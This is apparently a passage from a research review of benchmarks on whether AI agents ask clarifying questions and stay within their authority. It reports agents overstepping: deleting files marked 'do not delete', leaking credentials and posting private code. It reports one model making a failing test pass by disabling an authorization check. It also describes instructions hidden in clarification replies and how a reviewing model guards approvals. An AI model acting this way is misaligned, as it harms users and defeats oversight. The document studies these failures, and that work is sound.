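In the Full setting, the agent got the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the Hidden setting, it got only the summary. In the Interaction setting, it got the summary and had to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user, answering from the original issue and discussion, or otherwise replying that it didn't have the information. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, so by asking questions the agent could sometimes get information that the Full setting didn't include.

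| Model | Solved with questions | Share of its Full score | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | 46.0% | not stated | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 61% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | about 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | about 80% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | about 7% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 54% | 2.6 |

(The scores for DeepSeek-v2 and Llama combine separate results for runs that did and didn't obtain file locations.)

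Every model solved significantly more tasks in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, but significantly fewer than in the Full setting. The paper's often-quoted gain of "up to 74%" is over the Hidden setting, where the agent has the same summary but cannot ask questions. The gain is relative, since no model solved more than 46% of tasks when it could ask questions. For example, an increase from 20% to about 35% would be a 74% gain.

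Claude Sonnet 4 scored only slightly higher than Sonnet 3.5 when it could ask questions, although its share of 61% implies a Full score of almost 70%, compared with about 50% for the older model. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily regain its full performance when its questions are answered. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes got a file's location from the user and then searched the code for it anyway.

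The prompt required the models to ask, so these scores don't show that they knew when to. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a summary or a full issue and let them choose whether to ask. In the neutral prompt, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear; in the moderate one, to check carefully for missing details; and in the strong one, that success depended on having all the relevant details. An agent was right if it asked about a summary or didn't ask about a full issue, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

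| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the strong prompt, Sonnet 4 asked questions on 82% of the summaries and only 3% of the full issues. Llama asked questions on nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues. Qwen never asked any, and the researchers had to add a step to the main experiment in which it could only ask questions.

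Qwen's results support two of the three explanations. Missing information caused failures that a few answers repaired. But the agent could write useful questions and did so only when the procedure forced it to, which looks like poor judgment. A harness maintainer could add the same compulsory step, although it would also interrupt users whose requests were already clear.

### How often a missing detail matters

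The *Ambig-SWE* summaries leave out many details at once. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead removes one or two details from each task and runs agents repeatedly to test whether the loss matters. It classifies a missing detail as outcome-critical if the agent always fails without it, divergent if some runs succeed and the results vary, and benign if the agent reliably succeeds anyway.

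In one of their tasks, an agent must copy a spreadsheet into a new sheet, color the header cells sky blue (#87CEEB) and center the values horizontally. Another version leaves out the shade and the centering, so the agent is told only to change the header color and make sure the values "are in their cells". If three agents attempt this version and choose green, yellow and gray, all three fail and the missing details are classed as outcome-critical. If only one agent chooses the right blue and centers the values, the details are divergent. If all three do, the details are benign.

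Removing a detail can also produce a clear but different task. Without the age range, a request to find users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request to find all users. If every run fails the original test in the same way, a language model judges whether the agents did what the shortened request asked. If they did, the researchers discard the shortened request as a new task.

They made 233 shortened requests from 13 office tasks in a benchmark called TheAgentCompany:

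| Class | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 146 | 63% |
| Divergent | 54 | 23% |
| Benign | 15 | 6% |
| New task | 18 | 8% |

A missing detail therefore mattered in most cases, but 63% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary requests. The researchers favored details that a model had rated as important and hard to guess. Agents also failed many of these tasks with full instructions, so some of the failures after a deletion would have happened anyway. For the 40 outcome-critical versions that the researchers kept from this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 54% of the time on the originals.

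The published set has 285 versions from three benchmarks. Of these versions, 42% are outcome-critical, 33% are divergent and 25% are benign. Pu and colleagues largely chose this mix, so the percentages don't measure how often missing information matters.

Replacing a detail with a vague phrase did more damage than deleting it. With phrases such as "a specific shade of blue", 173 of the office requests were outcome-critical, compared with 146 after deletion. The researchers suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to guess confidently, while an obviously missing detail may prompt it to ask.

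They then compared success rates with and without a simulated user. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded, and averaged the rates across models.

| Benchmark | Full instructions | Gap | Gap with a user | Share of harm repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
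| SWE-Bench Pro (changing programs) | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

The scores with full instructions are somewhat inflated for MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro because the researchers picked tasks that particular models had already solved. Still, supplying the missing information helped mostly in the classes where it was expected to. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the outcome-critical versions without a user and 70% with one. On the divergent versions, its score rose from 73% to 77%.

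Models also differed in how much they used the help. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. Pu and colleagues add that missing information can cause further failures once work has begun, which is another reason a user's answers may not restore the full score.

### Search agents told to watch for ambiguity

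If agents fail to ask because they aren't looking for gaps, a reminder should help. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* with 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several web searches to answer. They made one to three steps of each question ambiguous, for example with a description that fits several people or films. A simulated user supplied a clue if the agent asked about the right thing.

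They scored detection with F1, which combines the share of ambiguous steps at which the agent asks the right question and the share of its questions that are warranted. If an agent asks the right question at 40% of the ambiguous steps and 80% of its questions are warranted, its F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 53%.

A reminder that the question might be ambiguous raised the average F1 of ten models from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the reminder, Claude Opus 4.7 detected far more of the ambiguity, but its share of correct answers fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

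Part of the reason is that errors compound. At 65% per ambiguous step, an agent gets past three in a row only about 27% of the time. Limited skill also matters, and the researchers measured this for some of the models by removing the ambiguity:

| Model | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, with reminder | Ambiguity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 81.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 71.4% |
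| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 74.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% | 15.2% | 42.9% |

Ambiguity lowered Gemini's score by about 40 points, and the reminder recovered 12 of them. Gemini failed only 19% of the questions once they were clear, so unresolved ambiguity was its main problem on this test. MiniMax failed 57% of the clear questions, and the reminder didn't help it.

Agents' behavior at the ambiguous steps suggests that noticing a problem often isn't enough. Agents that searched and then asked got past the step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed immediately and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. Tao and colleagues think the repeated searchers had often found several candidates and still didn't ask. That's plausible, but agents may also search more when a step is harder, so the figures don't show that searching made them worse. In Su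 and Cardie's experiment, giving models retrieved documents didn't make them better at recognizing ambiguous questions.

### Which gaps models miss

Tao and colleagues found that models often detected factual errors in a question more easily than ambiguous descriptions. An error conflicts with what the agent finds, but if a description fits several things, the agent can settle on a plausible one without finding any contradiction.

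In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced four kinds of fault into tasks involving operating systems, databases and online services. They compared agents that could ask questions with agents that couldn't. In the backup example, a missing cutoff date would be a parameter fault, and "the old ones" would be an expression fault. A request that hides the administrator's goal would have an intention fault. "Delete the archive, since there's another copy" would have a premise fault if no other copy existed.

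These are averages for seven models on the operating-system and database tasks:

| Fault | Relative loss without questions | Gain from questions |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 49.9% | 19.8 points |
| Expression | 45.5% | 14.8 points |
| Intention | 44.3% | 8.9 points |
| Premise | 40.8% | 8.4 points |

Asking questions helped more than twice as much with missing or wrong values as with false premises. This makes sense because an agent that needs a date to run a command has an obvious reason to ask for one. A false premise can leave the request looking complete, so the agent has to check a statement it has no particular reason to doubt.

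In the same experiment, when the request had a premise or parameter fault, agents used a high-risk tool before asking any effective question in more than 70% of the relevant runs. Using a high-risk tool isn't necessarily overstepping, so testing whether consulting the principal reduces overstepping would require explicit limits on the agent's authority.

In tasks that used online services, letting agents ask questions lowered their success rate, by about 25 points for requests with expression faults. Some agents stopped formatting their tool calls correctly once they could also send questions, and others gave up after an ordinary service error. Asking exposed weaknesses in the agents' skills and the harness design, so adding a way to ask doesn't guarantee an improvement, even when the request lacks needed information.

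In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied smaller gaps by deleting one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems. In one problem, the program must output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The models had no agent tools, but they could ask one question at a time before writing the program.

Several models asked about every missing rounding rule, and about two-thirds of missing units. No model asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. Models also rarely asked whether updates happen one by one or all at once. A programmer who has to print a number will wonder how many decimal places to use, but may not think about ties until two items have the same score.

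When a problem had one gap, the best model asked about it 30% of the time, but when a problem had two, no model found both more than 8% of the time. Fang and colleagues interpret this as a sharp decline in ability as gaps accumulate. But a model that finds each gap independently 30% of the time would find both 9% of the time, so the lower rate may not reflect a decline in ability.

More reasoning before answering didn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem without extended reasoning and 0.24 with it. Extended reasoning raised its score on the complete problems from 48.8% to 50.0%, but lowered its score on those with missing information from 38.2% to 34.3%.

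### Questions that help

An agent also has to ask about something useful. To find out which information matters most, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed different kinds of information from software issues and tested 700 of the resulting versions. They measured the importance of each kind with Shapley values, which average its contribution over the different orders in which the kinds can be counted, as in the earlier invented example of clear instructions and a stronger model.

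Descriptions of the error, such as an error message, had the strongest association with success (0.183), followed by details about how to implement the fix (0.098) and descriptions of what the program should do instead (0.057). The ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap, but an error message can point an agent to the faulty part of the code.

The researchers then studied which questions users could answer. They counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. "Share the stack trace" was answerable because the user can copy the program's record of where it failed. A person reporting a bug probably can't answer "What is the middleware execution order?", because that requires knowing the program's internal workings. Users were also better able to answer a request for a specific value, such as the Python version, than a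 question about which version would be best.

By this measure, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. As models asked more questions, the answerable share fell and the agent's success leveled off. Once a model has asked for the error message and the version number, it may have little left to ask that the user knows and hasn't already said.

The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were answerable and relevant to the task. They compared it with other models that questioned the user on behalf of the same coding agent:

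| Who asked | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three tasks out of 250, so the two were about equally effective, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. About 26% of its questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. This is good evidence that choosing questions well can make up for asking fewer.

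It's less clear why extra questions stop helping. The researchers argue that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. When they left answerability out of the training, the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks. But 34% of that version's questions were answerable, almost the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions led the agent to solve 29.6% of tasks. Unanswerable questions alone therefore can't explain the drop.

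### What questions cost the user

Pu and colleagues write that asking a question interrupts the user and delays the work, and that asking too many makes the user trust the agent less. In their experiments, GPT-5.2 asked most often. Of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any questions, 38% included unnecessary ones, as judged by a language model. The figure for Gemini 3 Flash was 8%.

The number of questions an agent asks can understate how much work the user must do to answer them. The most common fault in the agents' questions was poor quality, mainly because they combined several requests in one. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig give an example from GPT-5 nano, which asked a user for the exact build workflow, the commands, the intermediate steps and any custom scripts in a single question.

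Agents can adjust how often they ask questions when told how willing the user is to be interrupted. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with different descriptions of the user. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When the prompt described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, the agent asked 124. Access to the supervisor raised the average share of each task completed by 25.6 points, and access to the executive raised it by 16.7.

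The extra 142 questions therefore came with a further 8.9 points of progress. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive an interruption is and how valuable the task is, as in the rule for when to ask. The agent was also fairly selective, asking about once per run when the missing detail was outcome-critical and the supervisor was available, but only 0.22 times per run when the detail was benign and the user was the executive. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 could tell to some extent which gaps mattered, and that its usual rate of asking depended partly on what it assumed about the user.

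Waiting for clarification can also expose an agent to hostile input. *ASPI* (2026) studied attackers who hide instructions in the reply to an agent's question. The success rate of attacks on o3 rose from 1.8% to 34.0% when the task was ambiguous.

### Simulated users and planted gaps

All of these studies use language models to simulate users, and most of the simulated users have exactly the information the agent needs. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, the simulated user has the deleted details and answers questions about them, but for anything else it tells the agent to use its best judgment. An agent that asks the right question is therefore almost certain to get the right answer at once. A real administrator might answer the next day, misremember which folder is which, or not know the answer, like the shop owner with the failing checkout.

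Bao and colleagues varied the personality of the simulated users. Agents succeeded about 70% of the time with hurried users who decided quickly, but 57% with users who avoided giving details. Llama 4's success rate fell from 68% to 42%. Even the avoidant users had the correct information, so users who don't know the answer would probably lower success rates further. But a real user who is asked a question may notice and correct another mistake in the request, which most of these simulated users aren't set up to do.

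Planted gaps also differ from natural ones. Real issues that people had judged underspecified contained more code, error messages and file references than the summaries in *Ambig-SWE*. An agent could also recover some of the details removed from the summaries by itself, for example by running the program and reproducing the error. Such gaps make the job longer without leaving a choice open, so the lower score partly measures skill at investigating. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code so much more in the Hidden setting that *Ambig-SWE* tested it on only 100 tasks there to save money.

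Sometimes the agent can infer the missing information from the remaining text, even though the researchers expect it to ask. In one payroll task, Pu and colleagues deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The request still included attendance records and salary rates and called for a column named "Total Earnings", so most bookkeepers would know to do the calculation.

Fang and colleagues describe a problem in which the program must find the shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same backward) that begins with the given letters. The problem included a worked example, in which ABC becomes ABCBA. After the researchers removed the example, a model wrote a program that would return ABCCBA for ABC. They attribute the mistake to the missing information, but the problem still asked for the shortest palindrome, so the model seems to have misread a clear instruction.

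When experimenters remove information from a request, they also know the right answer to an agent's question about it. The administrator who hasn't thought about the billing archive in months may not have decided what to do with it. They would then have to decide before answering the agent, which would take time and effort that none of these experiments includes. These experiments also can't show how often people leave gaps in real requests, because nearly every task in them has one.

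## Whether agents stay within their authority

The experiments that removed information from a task mostly measured whether agents finished it. To measure overstepping, researchers must decide beforehand which actions are outside the agent's authority, leave those actions possible, and check whether the agent takes them. Several benchmarks now do this. Agents overstep more when instructions are vague, but capable agents also overstep when instructions are fairly clear.

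### Naming the target

UnderSpecBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, is the most systematic test of wording. It gives each of 69 software jobs 32 different wordings and changes nothing else. Ji and colleagues based each job on a documented incident, security flaw or tool manual. For each job, they wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand, then swapped phrases to produce the other 31. The wordings combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of clarity about the target and two levels of possible damage.

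One of the jobs is to delete a stale branch, a separate line of work on a program's code that nobody needs anymore. These invented wordings follow the benchmark's definitions:

| What changes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing left open | "Delete the branch login-test in the sandbox project." |
| Vague target | "Delete the old branch in the sandbox project." |
| Vague intent | "The branch login-test is still around in the sandbox project." |
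| More possible damage | "Delete the branch login-test in the project behind our live site." |
| All three | "The old branch is still around in the project behind our live site." |

Suppose the project has three old branches, and one holds a colleague's unfinished work. The right action is always to delete only login-test. An agent that deletes the colleague's branch has acted on the wrong target. An agent that deletes all three, or forces the deletion past a safety check, has also gone beyond the job.

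Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, with approval prompts turned off. These are the results for runs in which the agent acted. A run can count as both "wrong target" and "too broad".

| Instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent at its clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
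| Intent at its vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |

Instructions that were vague about what to do caused less harm than instructions that were vague about what to act on. An agent that reads "login-test is still around" can work out what the user probably wants, but if it reads "the old branch" and three branches fit that description, it can't tell which one the user means.

Agents acted in 70.9% of runs when the instruction named the target and in 59.5% when it used the vaguest wording. Combined with the table, these rates mean that agents overstepped in about 23% of all runs with a named target and 54% with the vaguest wording. Naming the target exactly would therefore have prevented more than half of the overstepping that occurred with the vaguest wording. This is strong evidence that unclear instructions cause overstepping, but the agents could have stopped and asked. Claude Haiku 4.5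 ended with a question in 38% to 45% of its runs, depending on the harness, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%.

Even when the instructions named the target, the agent exceeded its authority in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted. Some of those instructions were vague about intent, so clearer wording might have prevented some of these cases. In others, the agent may have used a broader command than the task needed.

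According to the benchmark's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary, but these percentages cover only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. When they acted, Haiku in Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness both violated a boundary in about 56% of runs. But Haiku acted in only 48% of its runs and DeepSeek in 83%, so Haiku overstepped much less often overall.

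Neither range is an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because three-quarters of the instructions were deliberately inexact about the target. Two of the three models, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were also small, and larger models might be better at working out which object the user means.

### Overstepping by agents that can do the work

Zhang and colleagues tested stronger models on a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They began with 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. For each case, they recorded the instruction, what would count as completing the task, and the actions the user had not authorized. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

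The researchers expanded these cases to 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare, by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. They checked that each task could be finished without exceeding the agent's authority. They then ran every task with each combination of four models, two levels of reasoning and three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best setup to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. A language model judged the runs, and a human reviewer agreed with it about overstepping in 97 of 100. The model checked only for the actions on each task's list, so it may have missed other oversteps. But the tasks recreate situations in which agents are known to have overstepped, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

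Agents overstepped their authority in 19.7% of unfinished runs and 19.1% of finished ones. If they overstepped mainly because they couldn't do the work, the gap should be larger. Across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning level and harness, completion and overstepping rates had a correlation of zero. That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 19 of the 24 combinations completed between 93% and 97% of tasks. But even among those 19, the overstepping rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, so agents that complete about the same share of tasks can differ widely in how often they overstep.

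Limited skill still contributed in some cases. When a user asked for a quarterly target from the agent's own workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched elsewhere on the computer, read a private finance file and ran out of steps without finishing.

Overall, agents overstepped their authority about as often with high reasoning effort (19.1%) as with low effort (19.3%). But with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning might help an agent notice a limit, but it might also help the agent justify crossing one.

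### Whether possible damage makes agents more careful

Under the rule for when to ask, an agent should be less willing to guess when a mistake would do more harm. Ji and colleagues found almost no sign of this. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. In both cases, they succeeded safely in about 43% of the runs where they acted.

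This may partly reflect the design of the test. Only the instruction changed, so an agent that read about a live system still found the same files and tools. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the value or sensitivity of what the agent could affect. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when overstepping would directly harm safety or privacy, and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. The difference was not statistically significant overall, though Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped clearly less often when harm was likely.

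Both benchmarks therefore suggest that agents give too little weight to possible damage. Poor judgment is a better explanation for this than unclear instructions, since in Ji and colleagues' test the instruction itself described the more dangerous setting.

The kind of system also affects how far a mistake spreads. In UnderSpecBench, agents went beyond the scope of the job in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing old issues, 59.8% on tasks that controlled deployments and web traffic, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks. An issue is a single object, but one routing rule may affect every visitor to a site, so an agent can name the right service in its command and still disrupt others.

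### Pressure from instructions and surroundings

People may give an agent a clear limit and then put it in a situation that makes crossing the limit tempting. Zhang and colleagues describe 14 such pressures. Five arise in the user's own instructions or settings:

- The instruction doesn't say where the job ends.
- A phrase has two plausible readings.
- An expired instruction still seems to apply.
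- Two goals conflict, and the user hasn't ranked them.
- A standing setting contradicts the current request.

The other nine come from the agent's surroundings. For example, the permitted way to do a task may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. A large collection of documents may make the agent lose track of an early detail that defines its limits. Someone without authority may make an action sound reasonable. Two of the nine are attacks, in which a planted file contains either an order to the agent or a forged approval.

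These pressures fit different explanations of misbehavior. An instruction with no stopping point is unclear, losing track of a detail suggests limited skill, and taking a forbidden shortcut suggests poor judgment. Separate overstepping rates for each pressure would therefore help identify the causes. Zhang and colleagues don't report these rates or the overall rates for instructions and surroundings, so their benchmark doesn't yet show how much of the overstepping came from the instructions.

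Across 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. The rate was higher under ordinary pressure for all four models and in all three harnesses. One possible reason is that developers train models to distrust commands planted in files, while a convenient shortcut looks like normal problem solving. Whatever the reason, much of the overstepping would continue even with defenses against attackers.

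### Stating the limits outright

Qu and colleagues tested what happens when the user states the limits of the agent's authority. They gave Claude Code 76 tasks with a paragraph describing what the user had and hadn't authorized, then the same tasks without that paragraph. These are the shares of runs in which the agent overstepped:

| Model | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
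| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Stating the limits reduced overstepping by at least three-quarters for every model. Since nothing else in the task changed, the lack of stated limits must have caused most of the overstepping in these tasks. A benchmark can therefore underestimate the problem if every prompt spells out the limits. It tests whether agents obey stated limits, but in practice users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it.

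The effect was far smaller in a larger set of 500 tasks. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of tasks when no limits were stated and 11.8% when they were stated explicitly. For MiniMax the rates were 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Qu and colleagues say they hand-picked the 76 tasks in the smaller set, so the effect there is an upper bound. They also varied several other features in the larger set, such as the files and the style of the request. The effect of stating limits probably ranges from large to very small, depending on the situation.

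Agents don't always obey explicit limits. In one cleanup task, GLM-4.6 deleted a file marked "do not delete", along with database records that the company needed for compliance. It described them as temporary leftovers. Clearer instructions could hardly have prevented this.

Other limits seem too obvious to state. One user told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that a test was failing with the message "unauthorized" and asked it to make the test pass. The model rewrote the program's authorization check to let everyone through. The user hadn't ruled this out, but a competent programmer would know that the check had a purpose.

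The harness affected overstepping more than the wording did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that Qu and colleagues describe as more inclined to ask before continuing. Agents in OpenHands also finished more tasks on average (74.8%, compared with 69.9% in Claude Code), so doing less work doesn't explain the lower rate. The exact rates should be treated with some caution because the researchers used fixed rules to detect overstepping, and when people reviewed 50 runs, they agreed with only 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged.

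*SNARE*, the follow-up study, found overstepping in 19.51% of tasks across four agent products and five models. This is close to the rate in AuthorizationBench, but the agreement means little because *SNARE* searches for situations that provoke overstepping, so its rate depends on how well the search works. In one task, the user asked only to move a database to a new format, and all four agents tested on it leaked the live system's credentials.

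### Who is responsible in a team

Unclear authority can also make agents do too little. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had one manager and eight programmers, each with a separate part to write.

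The instructions required the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. The agents couldn't meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one the agents gave up.

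Teams gave up much more safety than single agents. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent with Claude Mythos Preview, and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this largely to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their assigned part.

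The most useful single change was having the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with permission to alter any file. This raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26.4 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the estimated benefit fell to 6.4 points, which suggests that these three behaviors account for 76% of the benefit. This is a statistical association, though, and the language model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels.

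Telling all eight programmers that they were responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work. A safety lead combined with a written safety specification from the manager worked best, with an estimated gain of 32 points. The lead alone gave uneven results with two of the five Claude models tested. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, whereas it had the largest in the first task. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap in the second task.

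These teams had clear tasks and knew the safety goal, but they had no clear statement of who could act on it. A team's authority boundaries therefore need to specify what each agent should take care of as well as what it should leave alone. Depending on the team, an agent that edits another agent's file to protect patients might be overstepping or doing its job.

### Whether asking first keeps agents within their limits

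In AuthorizationBench, agents could ask a simulated user questions, and they consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped their authority in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others, so the odds of overstepping were about 0.59 times as high when agents consulted the user. Zhang and colleagues put this ratio at 0.60 after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning level and field of work.

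Because the agents chose when to ask, the results don't establish that asking prevents overstepping. An obvious limit might lead an agent both to ask and to be careful, even if the answer changes nothing. The adjustment accounts for the general field of work, such as finance or travel, but not for how obvious the limit was in each task.

The order of events is another problem. The agent contacted the user in 313 of the runs with overstepping, but in 214 of those (68%) it did so only after overstepping, too late to prevent the first violation. Counting only questions asked before the first violation wouldn't fully solve this, because an agent that oversteps at its second step has had little time to ask.

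Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the association as a causal benefit. A better test would randomly give some agents a way to reach the user, withhold it from others, and compare how often each group overstepped. It would also need a more realistic user. The simulated user knew exactly which actions were off-limits and had instructions to refuse any that the agent proposed, while real users are much more likely to say yes.

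### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A harness can use permission prompts to make the agent consult the user. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, the harness shows the user the proposed action and waits for approval. As in the backup example, this can stop a mistake whatever its cause, but only if the user reads the prompt.

Many users probably don't pay close attention to the permission prompts they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of prompts, and describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were safe.

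Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the results still show that people can miss a clearly dangerous command.

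Asking users for approval less often, but on bigger decisions, may work better than frequent permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, whereas a permission prompt may show a single command that is hard to interpret. However, the figure doesn't show that users reject the right plans, and they may often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

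Users can also approve more than they intend. Many harnesses let a user approve a whole type of command so that the prompt doesn't return, and an approval meant for one job can then permit actions in another that the user never considered. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measured how these approvals build up over a series of harmless tasks. After a single task in Goose, one of the agents it tested, every later action that would originally have required approval could run without it. Systems that matched approvals more narrowly accumulated less unused permission.

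Some overstepping consists of reading information, which would be hard to catch with any prompt about commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks through a user's bank activity to help plan a travel budget. The user may find the result helpful even if they didn't want the agent to look there.

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, has a second model review risky actions in place of the user. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that an action is safe. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of those using auto mode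 and 6.3% of those using manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

The reviewing model has to interpret vague instructions too. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it.

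In an early test on 52 real cases of overstepping, the reviewing model let 17% through. In most of those cases, it recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it sometimes took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) as permission for an agent to overwrite the project's shared history, which the request doesn't clearly give.

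## Whether more capable models know when to ask

The newest models do far better than those of early 2026 on tasks they can finish only by asking questions. But the gains don't closely follow general ability, and some strong models still ask poorly. The longest series of results comes from HiL-Bench, a benchmark released in April 2026 by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models.

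### How HiL-Bench works

Trinh and colleagues took 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model answers questions by writing database queries. They planted three to five gaps, which they call blockers, in each task, for a total of 1,131. About 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, in one task the model must count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is. Another is about schools in northern California, but the ones named are southern.

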